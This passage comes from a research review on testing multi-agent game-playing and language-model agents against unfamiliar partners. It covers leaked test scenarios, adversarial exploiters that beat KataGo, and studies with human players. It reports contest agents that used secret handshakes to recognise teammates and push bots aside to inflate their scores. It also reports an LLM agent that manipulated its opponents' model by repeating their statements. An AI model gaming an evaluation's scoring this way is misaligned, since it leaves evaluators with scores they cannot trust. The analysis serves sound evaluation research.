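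Reusing the practice scenarios in the final evaluation probably had a small statistical effect. At two submissions a day, a team could make 20 scored attempts in ten days. If all 20 entries were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best practice score would be about 0.09 too high. The practice scenarios made up only 12 of the 51 in the final evaluation, so the final score would be inflated by roughly 0.02. Teams that used the practice scores to redesign their agents could have gained more. Separate final scores for the 12 practice scenarios and the other 39 would show how much, but Trivedi and colleagues don't report them.

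Counting only the best of three entries adds a small further advantage. If the three are equally good, the best score is on average 0.85σ higher than a single entry's score, where σ is now the random error of a final score.

The number of teams above the baseline stayed at eight in every phase, so the leading teams kept at least some of their progress on the hidden scenarios. This is encouraging, but may be partly because the hidden scenarios weren't very new. The organisers made them with the same methods as the public ones, varying features such as the number of focal agents and the kinds of bots, and later suspected that the two sets were more alike than intended.

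They also trained a program to predict how eight of the entries would score, using only the entry, the game and four labels describing the scenario, such as whether the focal agents were visitors. Its average squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.042 for predicting each entry's average. If a few labels explain so much of the variation in an entry's scores, the 51 scenarios provide less evidence than 51 independent ones would.

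#### Agents that recognised their own team

The winning entry used no machine learning. Its programmers wrote a separate set of rules for each game, watched how the agents did in various scenarios and corrected their weaknesses. The rules included a way to tell focal agents from the organisers' bots.

In Territory, every focal agent starts by turning and firing its wall-claiming beam in a fixed sequence, so a neighbour that doesn't do the same must be a bot. Agents that meet later fire the beam once more to identify themselves. The programmers also allowed for bots that fire it by chance. A focal agent has only eight other players to identify itself to, so any player that fires more than eight times must be a bot.

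Another team of programmers used a similar trick in Clean Up. Their agents spend the first 30 steps lining up in the river, count themselves, and then divide the work. If there are two, one eats apples and the other cleans when necessary. If there are four or more, one always cleans, one cleans when necessary and the rest eat. The organisers had deliberately not told teams how many focal agents each scenario would contain, but these agents could find the number by counting.

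This behaviour fits the definition of partner overfitting, because an agent that relies on a secret signal will do better with its own teammates than with an equally able stranger, whom it treats as an outsider. The test rewarded this dependence because it often put several agents from the same team into one game. A tester could expose it by filling the focal places with agents from different teams, which would not know one another's signals.

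As a result, teams with high scores often left the bots with low rewards, especially teams whose agents followed hand-written rules. In one video from Territory, two focal agents remove the only bot from the game and then share the territory. In a Clean Up scenario where bots start cleaning if a focal agent does, the focal agents used their signals to get a bot to clean while they ate the apples.

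Trivedi and colleagues conclude that several high-performing agents were "overfitting too much despite the zero-shot generalization structure". They draw three lessons:

- Hand-written agents overfitted to the focal agents' reward more than trained agents did. The organisers had assumed that trained agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, and hadn't allowed for programmers who would.
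- Ranking teams separately in each game would have stopped them from winning through a few games. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others. More varied final scenarios would also have helped.
- Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial behaviour better than the focal agents' reward alone.

The first lesson may give machine learning too much credit. One team using reinforcement learning thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against everyone else. But it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone, mainly because the agents couldn't easily tell the two groups apart from the images they received. Another team using machine learning planned for its agents to identify themselves in the berry game by turning blue, but it mixed up the colour codes and discovered the mistake on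 the last day. More capable learning agents might well have managed both to tell the groups apart and to identify themselves.

#### Leakage or the wrong score

The organisers use "overfitting" for two problems that need different remedies. In the first, an agent does well because its developers have learned about the particular test scenarios. In the second, an agent scores well in any scenario, but the scoring rule doesn't measure what the organisers wanted. They wanted agents that achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but ranked them only by the focal agents' average reward.

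A tester can distinguish the effects of leaked information from those of the secret handshake by building new scenarios and keeping the same scoring rule. If the agent's score drops although the new scenarios are no harder, the old score depended on leaked information or luck. The handshake would probably still work, because the new bots wouldn't know the signal either. A test kept entirely out of training and design would therefore still have rewarded agents for removing a bot and dividing its territory.

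To discourage this, the organisers would have to change the score, for example by also counting the bots' rewards. That wouldn't fix leakage, since developers can tune an agent to two published measures as easily as to one. It also wouldn't suit games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an agent that leaves its opponents with little in those games is playing well.

### The 2024 Concordia contest

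The successor contest replaced trained game-players with language-model agents. 25 teams entered agents that negotiate and make decisions in written stories (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). In one story merchants haggle over fruit, and in another workers decide whether to strike. Another language model, called the game master, determines the outcome of the agents' actions.

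Every entry used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams couldn't change its weights and submitted only the code around it, which determined what the agent remembered and which questions it sent to the model before acting. This kept teams with larger budgets from winning by using a better model.

For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and receive a score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios, with new times, places, numbers of players and co-players. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest to the highest theoretically possible score. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, the rational agent.

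The paper gives a standard error of 0.005 for the average, but this can't include the uncertainty from having only 14 scenarios. If the average scores in different scenarios had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the choice of scenarios alone would produce a standard error of 0.2 / √14 = 0.05.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the development scenarios. The language model's weights never changed, so if the agents did overfit, it was because the designers read what their agents had said, rewrote instructions and tried again. All 20 teams that answered a survey had studied their agents' logs, and 16 had used scored submissions to find problems.

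Teams also learned from one another by watching the leaderboard, trying to guess rivals' tactics from the names of their agents, and changing their own strategies in response. Some gave their agents obscure names to prevent such guessing. A team could therefore benefit from feedback on a scenario without submitting anything itself, so it is hard to say how many attempts contributed to a winning entry.

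A rule against training on the test set would not cover any of this unless it also applied to people's design choices. Even when the model is fixed, people can tune their code to its weaknesses. One team's agent repeated and altered its opponents' statements to exploit the way language models respond to earlier text. The held-out scenarios changed the stories and the co-players, but Smith and colleagues report results with only one model, so their results don't show whether such tactics would work on another.

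The lower scores could also have causes other than overfitting. Some of the final scenarios contained uncooperative co-players, which may have made them harder, and participants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. The paper also doesn't compare each agent's development score with its final score.

Running an untuned agent in both phases would help to separate these explanations. Suppose it scored 0.55 in development and 0.45 in the final, while a heavily tuned agent fell from 0.70 to 0.50. The untuned agent's drop suggests that the final scenarios were harder by 0.10. The tuned agent lost 0.20, so about 0.10 of its loss would be due to tuning or lucky selection. It would still outscore the untuned agent by 0.05 in the final.

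#### A change of co-players

The contest ended with a round in which the top five agents and the rational agent played one another. MegaMind, which had come first on the held-out scenarios, finished last by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, behind even the rational agent, which had been 16th. Three ranking methods based on voting placed MegaMind fourth. The overall winner had been fourth by Elo on the held-out scenarios.

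The earlier ranking was not very precise, so this reversal does not necessarily mean the held-out test failed. MegaMind's rating was 1,588 and the eventual winner's was 1,564. With that gap, the usual Elo formula predicts that the higher-rated player should win only about 53% of the time. Choosing the top agent from 26 also tends to pick one that was lucky.

The co-players had also changed. MegaMind now faced the rational agent and four rival entries built to win the same contest. An agent that handles the organisers' characters well may do worse against such rivals. Together, the two rounds offer evidence about performance with both kinds of co-player.

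Secret signals were also less useful, because opponents from other teams wouldn't know them. Two teams had built agents that tried to recognise copies of themselves or likely allies and cooperate with them. These teams came 20th and 23rd on the held-out scenarios and didn't reach the final round. Recognising their own side evidently didn't make up for the agents' other weaknesses in this contest, although it was part of the winning entry in the Melting Pot contest.

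### Keeping a final set sealed

*The Generic Holdout* recommends that researchers explore freely on one set of data and use the held-out set only to confirm a finding before they publish it. For multi-agent tests, this would mean building three sets of scenarios. Developers could train and experiment with the first and receive occasional, rounded scores on the second. The organisers would use the third once, after all entries are final.

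The Melting Pot contest could have come close to this with little loss of precision. If its organisers had left the 12 practice scenarios out of the final ranking, 39 scenarios that nobody had received scores on would have remained. Assuming independent scenarios of equal weight, the sampling error would have been only √(51/39) = 1.14 times as large.

Different scenarios would still reflect the designers' shared habits, so the third set should preferably come from people who didn't build the other two. They might train their bots with other methods, or use models of human players, such as the Hanabi proxies, which developers can already use only once per registered experiment.

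Held-out test scenarios don't stay secret for long. Trivedi and colleagues planned to publish all their contest scenarios, which lets other researchers check the results but also lets entrants in the next contest train on them, so organisers have to keep building new ones. In the meantime, organisers could at least publish the number of scored attempts behind each result, so readers can judge how much of a narrow lead might be luck.

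## Searching for the partners that an average score hides

Even when nothing about the test partners leaks, a held-out score only estimates how well an agent does on average with co-players from the same source as those partners. If a tester made all the bots with one training method and a short list of rewards, the score applies to other bots that this procedure might have produced. It may be a poor guide to how the agent would do with people, or against an opponent looking for a weakness.

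### How precise the average is

Playing more games with the same partners doesn't make those partners more representative. Let s be the standard deviation of the agent's average score from one partner to another, and g the standard deviation from one game to the next with the same partner. With n partners and m games with each, the standard error of the overall average is:

√( s²/n + g²/(n·m) )

More games shrink only the second term. With s = 0.2 and g = 0.3, the standard errors are:

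| Partners | Games with each | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 0.064 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 0.058 |
| 51 | 10 | 510 | 0.031 |
| 51 | 1,000 | 51,000 | 0.028 |

A test of 510 games with 51 partners is nearly twice as precise as a test of 12,000 games with 12 partners. The 2023 Melting Pot contest had 12 practice scenarios and 51 final ones. If each scenario counts as one independent draw, a practice score would be accurate to within about 0.12 and a final score to within about 0.06. Both margins would be wider if some scenarios resembled one another.

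### Failures too rare to meet

A precise average can still hide a partner with whom the agent fails completely. If the agent fails with 1% of possible partners, the chance that 51 independent draws include none of them is 0.99⁵¹, or about 60%. Even if the test includes one, the average hardly changes. An agent that scores 0.8 with 99% of partners and 0 with the other 1% has a true average of 0.792, and the difference of 0.008 is far smaller than the standard error.

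A perfect record can also hide a fairly common problem. An agent that has no failures with 51 partners could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%, because an agent with that rate would pass the test 5% of the time. If 1% of partners cause failures, a tester would need 299 partners for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

How much such a failure matters depends on who chooses the partners. A delivery robot that meets pedestrians at random would fail with about one in a hundred of them. But an opponent who profits from the failure can learn what behaviour causes it and use that behaviour in every game, even if ordinary players rarely do.

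### Training an exploiter against the agent

Instead of drawing more partners at random, a tester can search for a bad one. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, let v be the most that the agent's side can guarantee itself on average, whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of a policy π is how far it can fall below that:

E(π) = v − min over σ of U(π, σ)

Here U(π, σ) is the agent's expected reward against an opponent who follows σ. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines the same quantity from the opponent's side, as the amount a best response earns above the value of the game.

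In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, since no opponent can beat it on average. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays scissors wins every round. Playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper gains an average of 0.25 per round.

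For a game as large as Go, nobody can calculate the minimum over all opponents, but a tester can estimate it:

1. Freeze the agent, so that it no longer learns.
2. Treat it as part of the environment, which leaves the exploiter with an ordinary single-agent learning problem.
3. Train exploiters from several random seeds, with a reward for winning.
4. Choose the best exploiter and play new games with it, so that a lucky result doesn't inflate the estimate.
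5. Subtract the agent's average reward in those games from v.

The damage a trained exploiter does is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because a better exploiter might do more. If training fails to produce a successful exploiter, the agent may be robust or the search may have been too weak.

Melting Pot's exploiters train against the tester's bots, whereas here the exploiter trains against the agent under test.

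*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the method by training a PPO agent against each frozen policy until the agent stops improving, then using the agent's success rate as the estimate. A policy trained only on a single-player version of the task was easier to exploit than almost all the policies trained with an opponent. Training with others evidently made these agents more robust, though it can also make agents dependent on one another.

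### Robots that lose to an opponent lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) trained exploiters, which they call adversaries, against simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runners and blockers had learned through self-play against earlier versions of each other, and an ordinary blocker won 47% of its games.

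The adversary won 86% of its games without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary was winning through what the runner saw. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary but did much worse against the ordinary blocker.

Random testing would probably have missed this. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of their games in the same contest, so strange behaviour alone rarely beat the runner. Finding the harmful behaviour required training, but less than 3% as many steps as it took to train the victims.

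The search didn't always succeed. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing at once, the adversary beat one victim in 88% of games by kneeling in the centre of the ring. It won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than the ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues argue that the victims weren't closely tied to their training partners, because the victims could beat a range of opponents. These failures also fall outside the definition of partner overfitting, since a blocker that can't stand is less able than the ones the runner trained with. An agent can therefore pass a fair test for overfitting and still be easy to exploit. Both problems can arise because training gives an agent no reason to handle situations that its training opponents never create.

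### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots weren't especially good at their games, so a stronger agent might have been safe. Wang and colleagues tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. It had learned through self-play, using the equivalent of over 15,000 days of computing on one graphics processor.

Their first adversary needed 0.13% of that computing and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo didn't search ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go put the adversary ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

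They trained a second adversary against this protected version, using about 14% of KataGo's computing. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually remains over 99% sure of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It failed even when it could examine many positions before each move:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
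|---|---|---|
| None (protected version) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 positions | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. When it searches 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

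The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, so it would never stand out as a dangerous opponent in a ranking by general strength.

Other programs shared the weakness, and a person could exploit it too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

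Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019. Years of games against ordinary opponents had apparently not revealed the weaknesses that a dedicated search found.

### Defences that stop only the known attack

A tester who finds an exploiter can train the agent against it. Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary then won at least as often as the first originally had, using a different method, tripping the runner up.

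Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, starting a small share of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack a victim and the victim learned to defend itself. For the third, they trained a program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness.

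They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Program's search per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, to December 2023 | Trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
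| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack without a ring used 6% as much compute as its victim's training. The two adversaries that attacked the nine-round defence used 26% and less than 5%. A human expert could again reproduce several of the attacks.

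After nine rounds, the victim lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. Using those adversaries as the final test would have made the problem look solved, but the victim had trained against them. The tester needed a new adversary, just as a developer who has tuned an agent on one set of scenarios needs a new set to test it.

The same defence illustrates why exploiters give only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is. The separately trained adversary won just 4% of games when the victim searched 4,096 positions, but the last adversary in the series won 42% even when the victim searched 65,536. From the 4% result alone, more search would have seemed to fix the weakness.

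Still, the defences increased the resources needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability comes from self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that matches its strength and chooses moves the same way. They suggest trying methods that keep a population of strategies, such as the one that reduced dependence in laser tag, but they didn't test any.

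### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft program of Vinyals and colleagues, had such a population, with exploiters built into training. Its designers called this population the league. It began with three kinds of learning agent, and frozen copies of them joined as training went on:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three sides, or races, learned to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The remaining 15% went to past exploiters and to earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.
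- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once one had beaten all three in more than 70% of its games, or had run out of time, a copy joined the league and the exploiter started again from a policy that imitated people.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

After 44 days, the league had almost 900 members. To avoid wasting games on easy opponents, a main agent chose each past member with probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where x was its chance of beating that member and p set how strongly it favoured hard opponents. For example, if p were 2 and the agent could choose from only three past members, which it beat 100%, 90% and 50% of the time, it would play them in 0%, 4% and 96% of these games.

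In smaller experiments with one map and one race, Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents without exploiters:

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against its own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

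Self-play's Elo rating was almost as high as that of the mixture in the last row. Under the usual formula, the mixture has only a 53% chance of beating it. But the average rating didn't show that the self-play agent lost more than half the time to an earlier version of itself.

Adding the main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding the league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A separate score for how hard the whole league was to exploit rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent later gave each exploiter a specific goal, and reported that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

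Exploiters that take part in training can't also provide an independent test, so the AlphaStar team trained separate validation agents to follow particular human strategies and kept them out of the league. The main agents did better against them as training continued, which is good evidence that league training helped against unfamiliar players who use known strategies. But this test wouldn't reveal a weakness like KataGo's, which human players hadn't used until a program found it.

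AlphaStar's games against people online had a similar limit. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it and prepare for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues say that these games didn't directly measure how easily opponents could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play.

### Partners who could ruin any score

In a cooperative game, a search for the worst possible partner finds one who refuses to cooperate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Overcooked, where a partner can stand in front of the delivery counter for the whole game. No agent can then deliver any soup, so every agent, good or bad, has a worst-case score of zero. Gleave and colleagues left out collaborative games such as driving because even the best policy may be exploitable in them.

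A more useful measure is regret, the difference between what the agent earns with a partner and what a best response to that partner would earn:

regret(π, σ) = max over π′ of U(π′, σ) − U(π, σ)

For example, an agent might get these results with three partners:

| Partner | Agent's reward | Best response's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the delivery counter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only serves soup | 40 | 200 | 160 |
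| Works slowly at every job | 90 | 120 | 30 |

Searching for the lowest reward finds the first partner, with whom nobody could do better, while searching for the highest regret finds the second, who needs someone to fill the pots. *ZSC-Eval* similarly compares the agent with the best response by dividing the agent's reward by the best response's, though this ratio is meaningless for the partner who blocks the counter.

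To measure regret, a tester has to train a best response to every partner. If that training falls short, the regret will look smaller than it is. A search for high regret can also be unfair to the newcomer, because the best response has already learned the partner's habits. In the game with nine 1-point levers and one worth 0.9, for example, each possible partner might always pull one particular lever. A newcomer that has to choose without knowing which one can't bring its greatest regret below 0.89, however well it was trained.

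In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) restrict the search to adversaries that are a best response to at least one policy their partner could follow. In their example, the agent under test chooses A or B, while the adversary can choose an action E that loses a point whatever the agent does. An unrestricted adversary always chooses E, which teaches the agent nothing. E is never a best response, so the restricted adversary can't choose it. If the agent always plays A, the restricted adversary plays D, which would have been the right reply to B. The agent can then improve by playing A and B half the time each, which guarantees it an average of 0.5.

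The method enforces this rule with a third agent, the manipulator. The adversary trains only to do well with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to steer the adversary into habits that don't suit the agent under test. One version searches for high regret, meaning partners with whom another agent does well and the tested agent doesn't. Lauffer and colleagues report that their methods avoid deliberate sabotage and outperform earlier ones in several cooperative games. But their rule still permits arbitrary conventions. Always pulling lever 4 is a best response to a partner who does the same, so the adversary can still use it to make a newcomer fail.

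A tester can also measure sabotage directly. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) did this for agents trained to be incompatible with one another. Such an agent should learn a different convention, but it can get the same low score by ruining the game, and a partner that does so reveals very little about the agent being tested. The researchers added a boundary to a simple game, and an agent could end the game early by crossing it. They trained eight agents with each of several methods and counted how many games between agents from the same population ended this way. Their method led to less sabotage than two earlier ones, including CoMeDi, which came second in the PopGen tests.

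### Unit tests for particular situations

Programmers often check software with unit tests, each of which sets up one situation and compares the result with the right answer. Knott and colleagues wrote such tests for Overcooked, choosing situations in which a sensible player's action would be obvious. The tests fall into three groups:

- Unusual states of the kitchen. For example, a finished soup is already on the counter, and the agent should deliver it.
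- Unusual partners whom the agent can handle without remembering earlier events. For example, a partner insists on delivering soup, and the agent should get out of the way.
- Partners whom the agent can recognise only by remembering what they did. For example, a partner has stopped moving, and the agent should take over its work.

Each test had several starting positions, because trained agents can react to irrelevant details such as where a plate lies. The researchers ran 50 trials and recorded how often the agent succeeded. They also measured each agent's average reward with 20 validation partners, ten that imitated people and ten that were planning programs with human-like limitations.

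None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. Higher scores were possible, since a planning program at its most capable settings scored 86%, 95% and 75% on the three groups of tests. The program had almost no memory, so its 75% on the third group suggests that many of those tests don't really require memory.

Average reward often failed to predict the test results. Agents that began their training games from situations in human play did better on the tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of imitators and planning programs raised the average reward but did not improve the overall test results, compared with training on imitators alone. Knott and colleagues think this was because the validation partners, although held out from training, came from the same kind of mixture, so agents scored higher for being used to it. In other comparisons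 the two measures agreed. For example, agents that trained with 20 imitators instead of one improved on both.

These agents are several years old, and the results come from one game. The tests also cover only situations that somebody thought of, although the researchers added some after watching agents play and trying to make them fail. A tester could add a test for every exploit that an adversary finds, but each test would check only for that exploit. For example, KataGo's later versions would have passed a test based on the original ring attack while still losing to a larger ring.

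## What happened when agents left the training setting

Bots, clones and exploiters are substitutes for the players an agent will eventually meet. A few research teams have also tested jointly trained agents with people, human-like programs or unfamiliar rivals. Their results show how the agents failed and whether an easier test would have predicted the failures.

### People in the kitchen

In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, earning 20 points for each soup. Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to cause more trouble here than in Go or StarCraft, because an opponent's mistakes help the agent while a partner's mistakes hurt it. In their competitive example, an agent chooses an option that guarantees at least 3 points, and gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it chooses an option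 worth 8 points with a perfect partner, and gets 1 because its partner makes a mistake.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a model of human play on each half, one to use in training and one to hold out as a test partner. They then paired the held-out model with self-play agents and with agents from a population of three that had trained together. Both kinds struggled to score as much as a simple imitation of human play. An agent that had trained with the other human model did much better.

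Next, 60 people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model did better than the other two kinds in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Testing with the held-out model had therefore correctly identified the best agent, but the differences between agents were smaller with people.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agents kept carrying soup along one route even when somebody was standing in the way. People could work this out and move aside, but the model of human play couldn't learn during a game. The simulated and human results aren't exactly comparable, because the researchers improved their training settings after the human study and updated only the simulated results.

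Some failures came from arbitrary conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people who went the other way. Other failures came from situations that never arose in training. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one, and waited beside it while their human partners filled the bottom one.

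Many people also seemed to be testing the agent by getting in its way, which a model of cooperative play wouldn't predict. The researchers left out 41 games because the recordings were broken or the players uncooperative. With those games included, the advantage over self-play agents was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06 instead of 0.01). Excluding uncooperative players makes sense for studying cooperation, but an agent released to the public would meet them too.

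### Partners of every skill level

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to prepare agents for people without recording any. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately through self-play, and keep three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the finished agent, and finished.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them.

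The partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and their older versions differ in skill. Since the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Tests with people are expensive, so the team first used three groups of held-out agents to decide which agents to put in front of people. One was a clone of human play, another contained 60 self-play agents of varied design and skill, and the last contained untrained agents. These groups served as a validation set, and the people as the final test. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game, with and without older versions among the training partners:

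| Held-out partner | With older versions | Finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last two groups came from much the same source as the training partners, so high scores with them may partly reflect familiarity. The clone of human play is a more independent check, and with it fictitious co-play even beat an agent that had trained with another such clone. Adding more training partners raised the score with the clone from 8.4 with four self-play runs to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

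The researchers then recruited 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a changing selection of agents and earned ten cents per soup. People delivered more soups with a fictitious co-play agent than with any of the other agents. Leaving out the older versions lowered the score with people, as it had with the held-out agents.

The older versions probably helped because people spent much of the game standing still. A skilled self-play agent rarely does this, so an agent trained only with such partners gets little practice working around somebody who isn't moving. The fictitious co-play agents also used two pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

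The number of soups didn't fully predict which partners people liked. People delivered about as many soups with an agent trained on human play as with one from a population that had trained together, but they clearly preferred the agent trained on human play. They liked the fictitious co-play agent best, though its lead over the agent trained on human play was barely significant (p = 0.047).

The method could have looked worse with different held-out partners. In the PopGen experiments, adding older versions of agents to the training population lowered the average reward, though this may be partly chance. The held-out partners in those experiments were simple scripts, whereas the people in Strouse and colleagues' study varied in skill and were often slow.

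### Unfamiliar people in unfamiliar kitchens

A household robot would have to deal with a new person and a new kitchen at the same time. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for this with a method they call cross-environment co-play. They first trained self-play agents across many program-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent in such kitchens with six of those agents, including early, middle and late versions of each.

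The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later. Predicting this well required accounting for the partner's next action, which encouraged the agent to learn how partners behave. In one test, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled enough to help fill it. With a less skilled partner, it was more likely to use a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

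Zhang and colleagues tested their method, cross-environment co-play, in five standard kitchens that they had kept out of its training. Most of the rival methods had trained in those kitchens. Cross-environment co-play still came first on average when agents from different training runs were paired, and first when paired with a held-out agent trained to imitate human play. It also came first in 100 newly generated kitchens, where the methods trained on single kitchens failed.

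Seventy-three people then played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in one of two kitchens. Cross-environment co-play scored highest in both, and people rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. But each game lasted only 200 steps, so the study gives little evidence about what happens once people and agents have got used to each other. Both kitchens were also standard research tests, new to the agent but much simpler than a home.

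### How well the substitutes predicted people

In all three studies, the method that scored best with held-out agents later did best with people. Carroll and colleagues compared three methods with people, Strouse and colleagues four main ones, and Zhang and colleagues six. Random guessing would have picked the winner in all three studies with a probability of 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/6, or one in 72.

This overstates the evidence, because each team was presenting a method it favoured and would have had less reason to publish if that method had won with held-out agents and then lost with people. The tests could also identify the best method easily if it was much better than the rest. The *ZSC-Eval* comparison used whole rankings, and there a model of human play was a good guide in only one of two kitchens.

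Held-out agents are less useful for estimating the score an agent will get with people. Carroll and colleagues' model of a human player exaggerated the self-play agents' disadvantage because it couldn't adapt, but a cooperative model could make an agent look too good if people tend to obstruct it. Strouse and colleagues used games of 540 steps with agents and 300 with people, so a developer couldn't use scores from the first directly to predict scores in the second.

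Given these results, it is sensible to test many methods with held-out agents and a few of the best with people. The human study could also include one or two methods that did poorly with the held-out agents. This would help to check the agent tests by showing whether those methods work better with people than the ones that scored well.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They need temporary allies because a unit can rarely advance without support from another. In the version without messages, allies have to coordinate through their moves alone. If one player orders a unit to support an attack from Munich and the ally attacks from Berlin, the support is wasted.

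Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA through self-play, without any human games. On each turn, it considers a limited set of moves, looks for an approximate equilibrium between the players and learns from the result. The researchers also trained a version that started from networks trained on human games.

Each test game put one agent against six copies of another. One of the opponents was SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

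| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human games | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA was very strong when it filled six of the seven places, but slightly below average when it played alone against six SearchBots. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that it had learned a style of play very different from that of humans, which worked well only among players who shared it. DORA did better against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker program trained on human games, scoring 22.8%.

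The last two rows are the clearest evidence of partner overfitting, because the two runs used the same method and were presumably about equally able. As outsiders they averaged 5.4%, which is 63% below the 14.3% each would average among copies of itself. The developers needed only a second training run to see this. Self-play scores couldn't have shown it, because seven copies of any agent average 14.3% however well they play.

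But a test with DORA agents from another run would have been a poor way to choose an agent to play among human-like players. In a game with six DORA agents, the agent that started from human games scored 3.2%, the same as the second DORA run. With six SearchBots, which played like people, it scored more than three times as much as the first DORA run.

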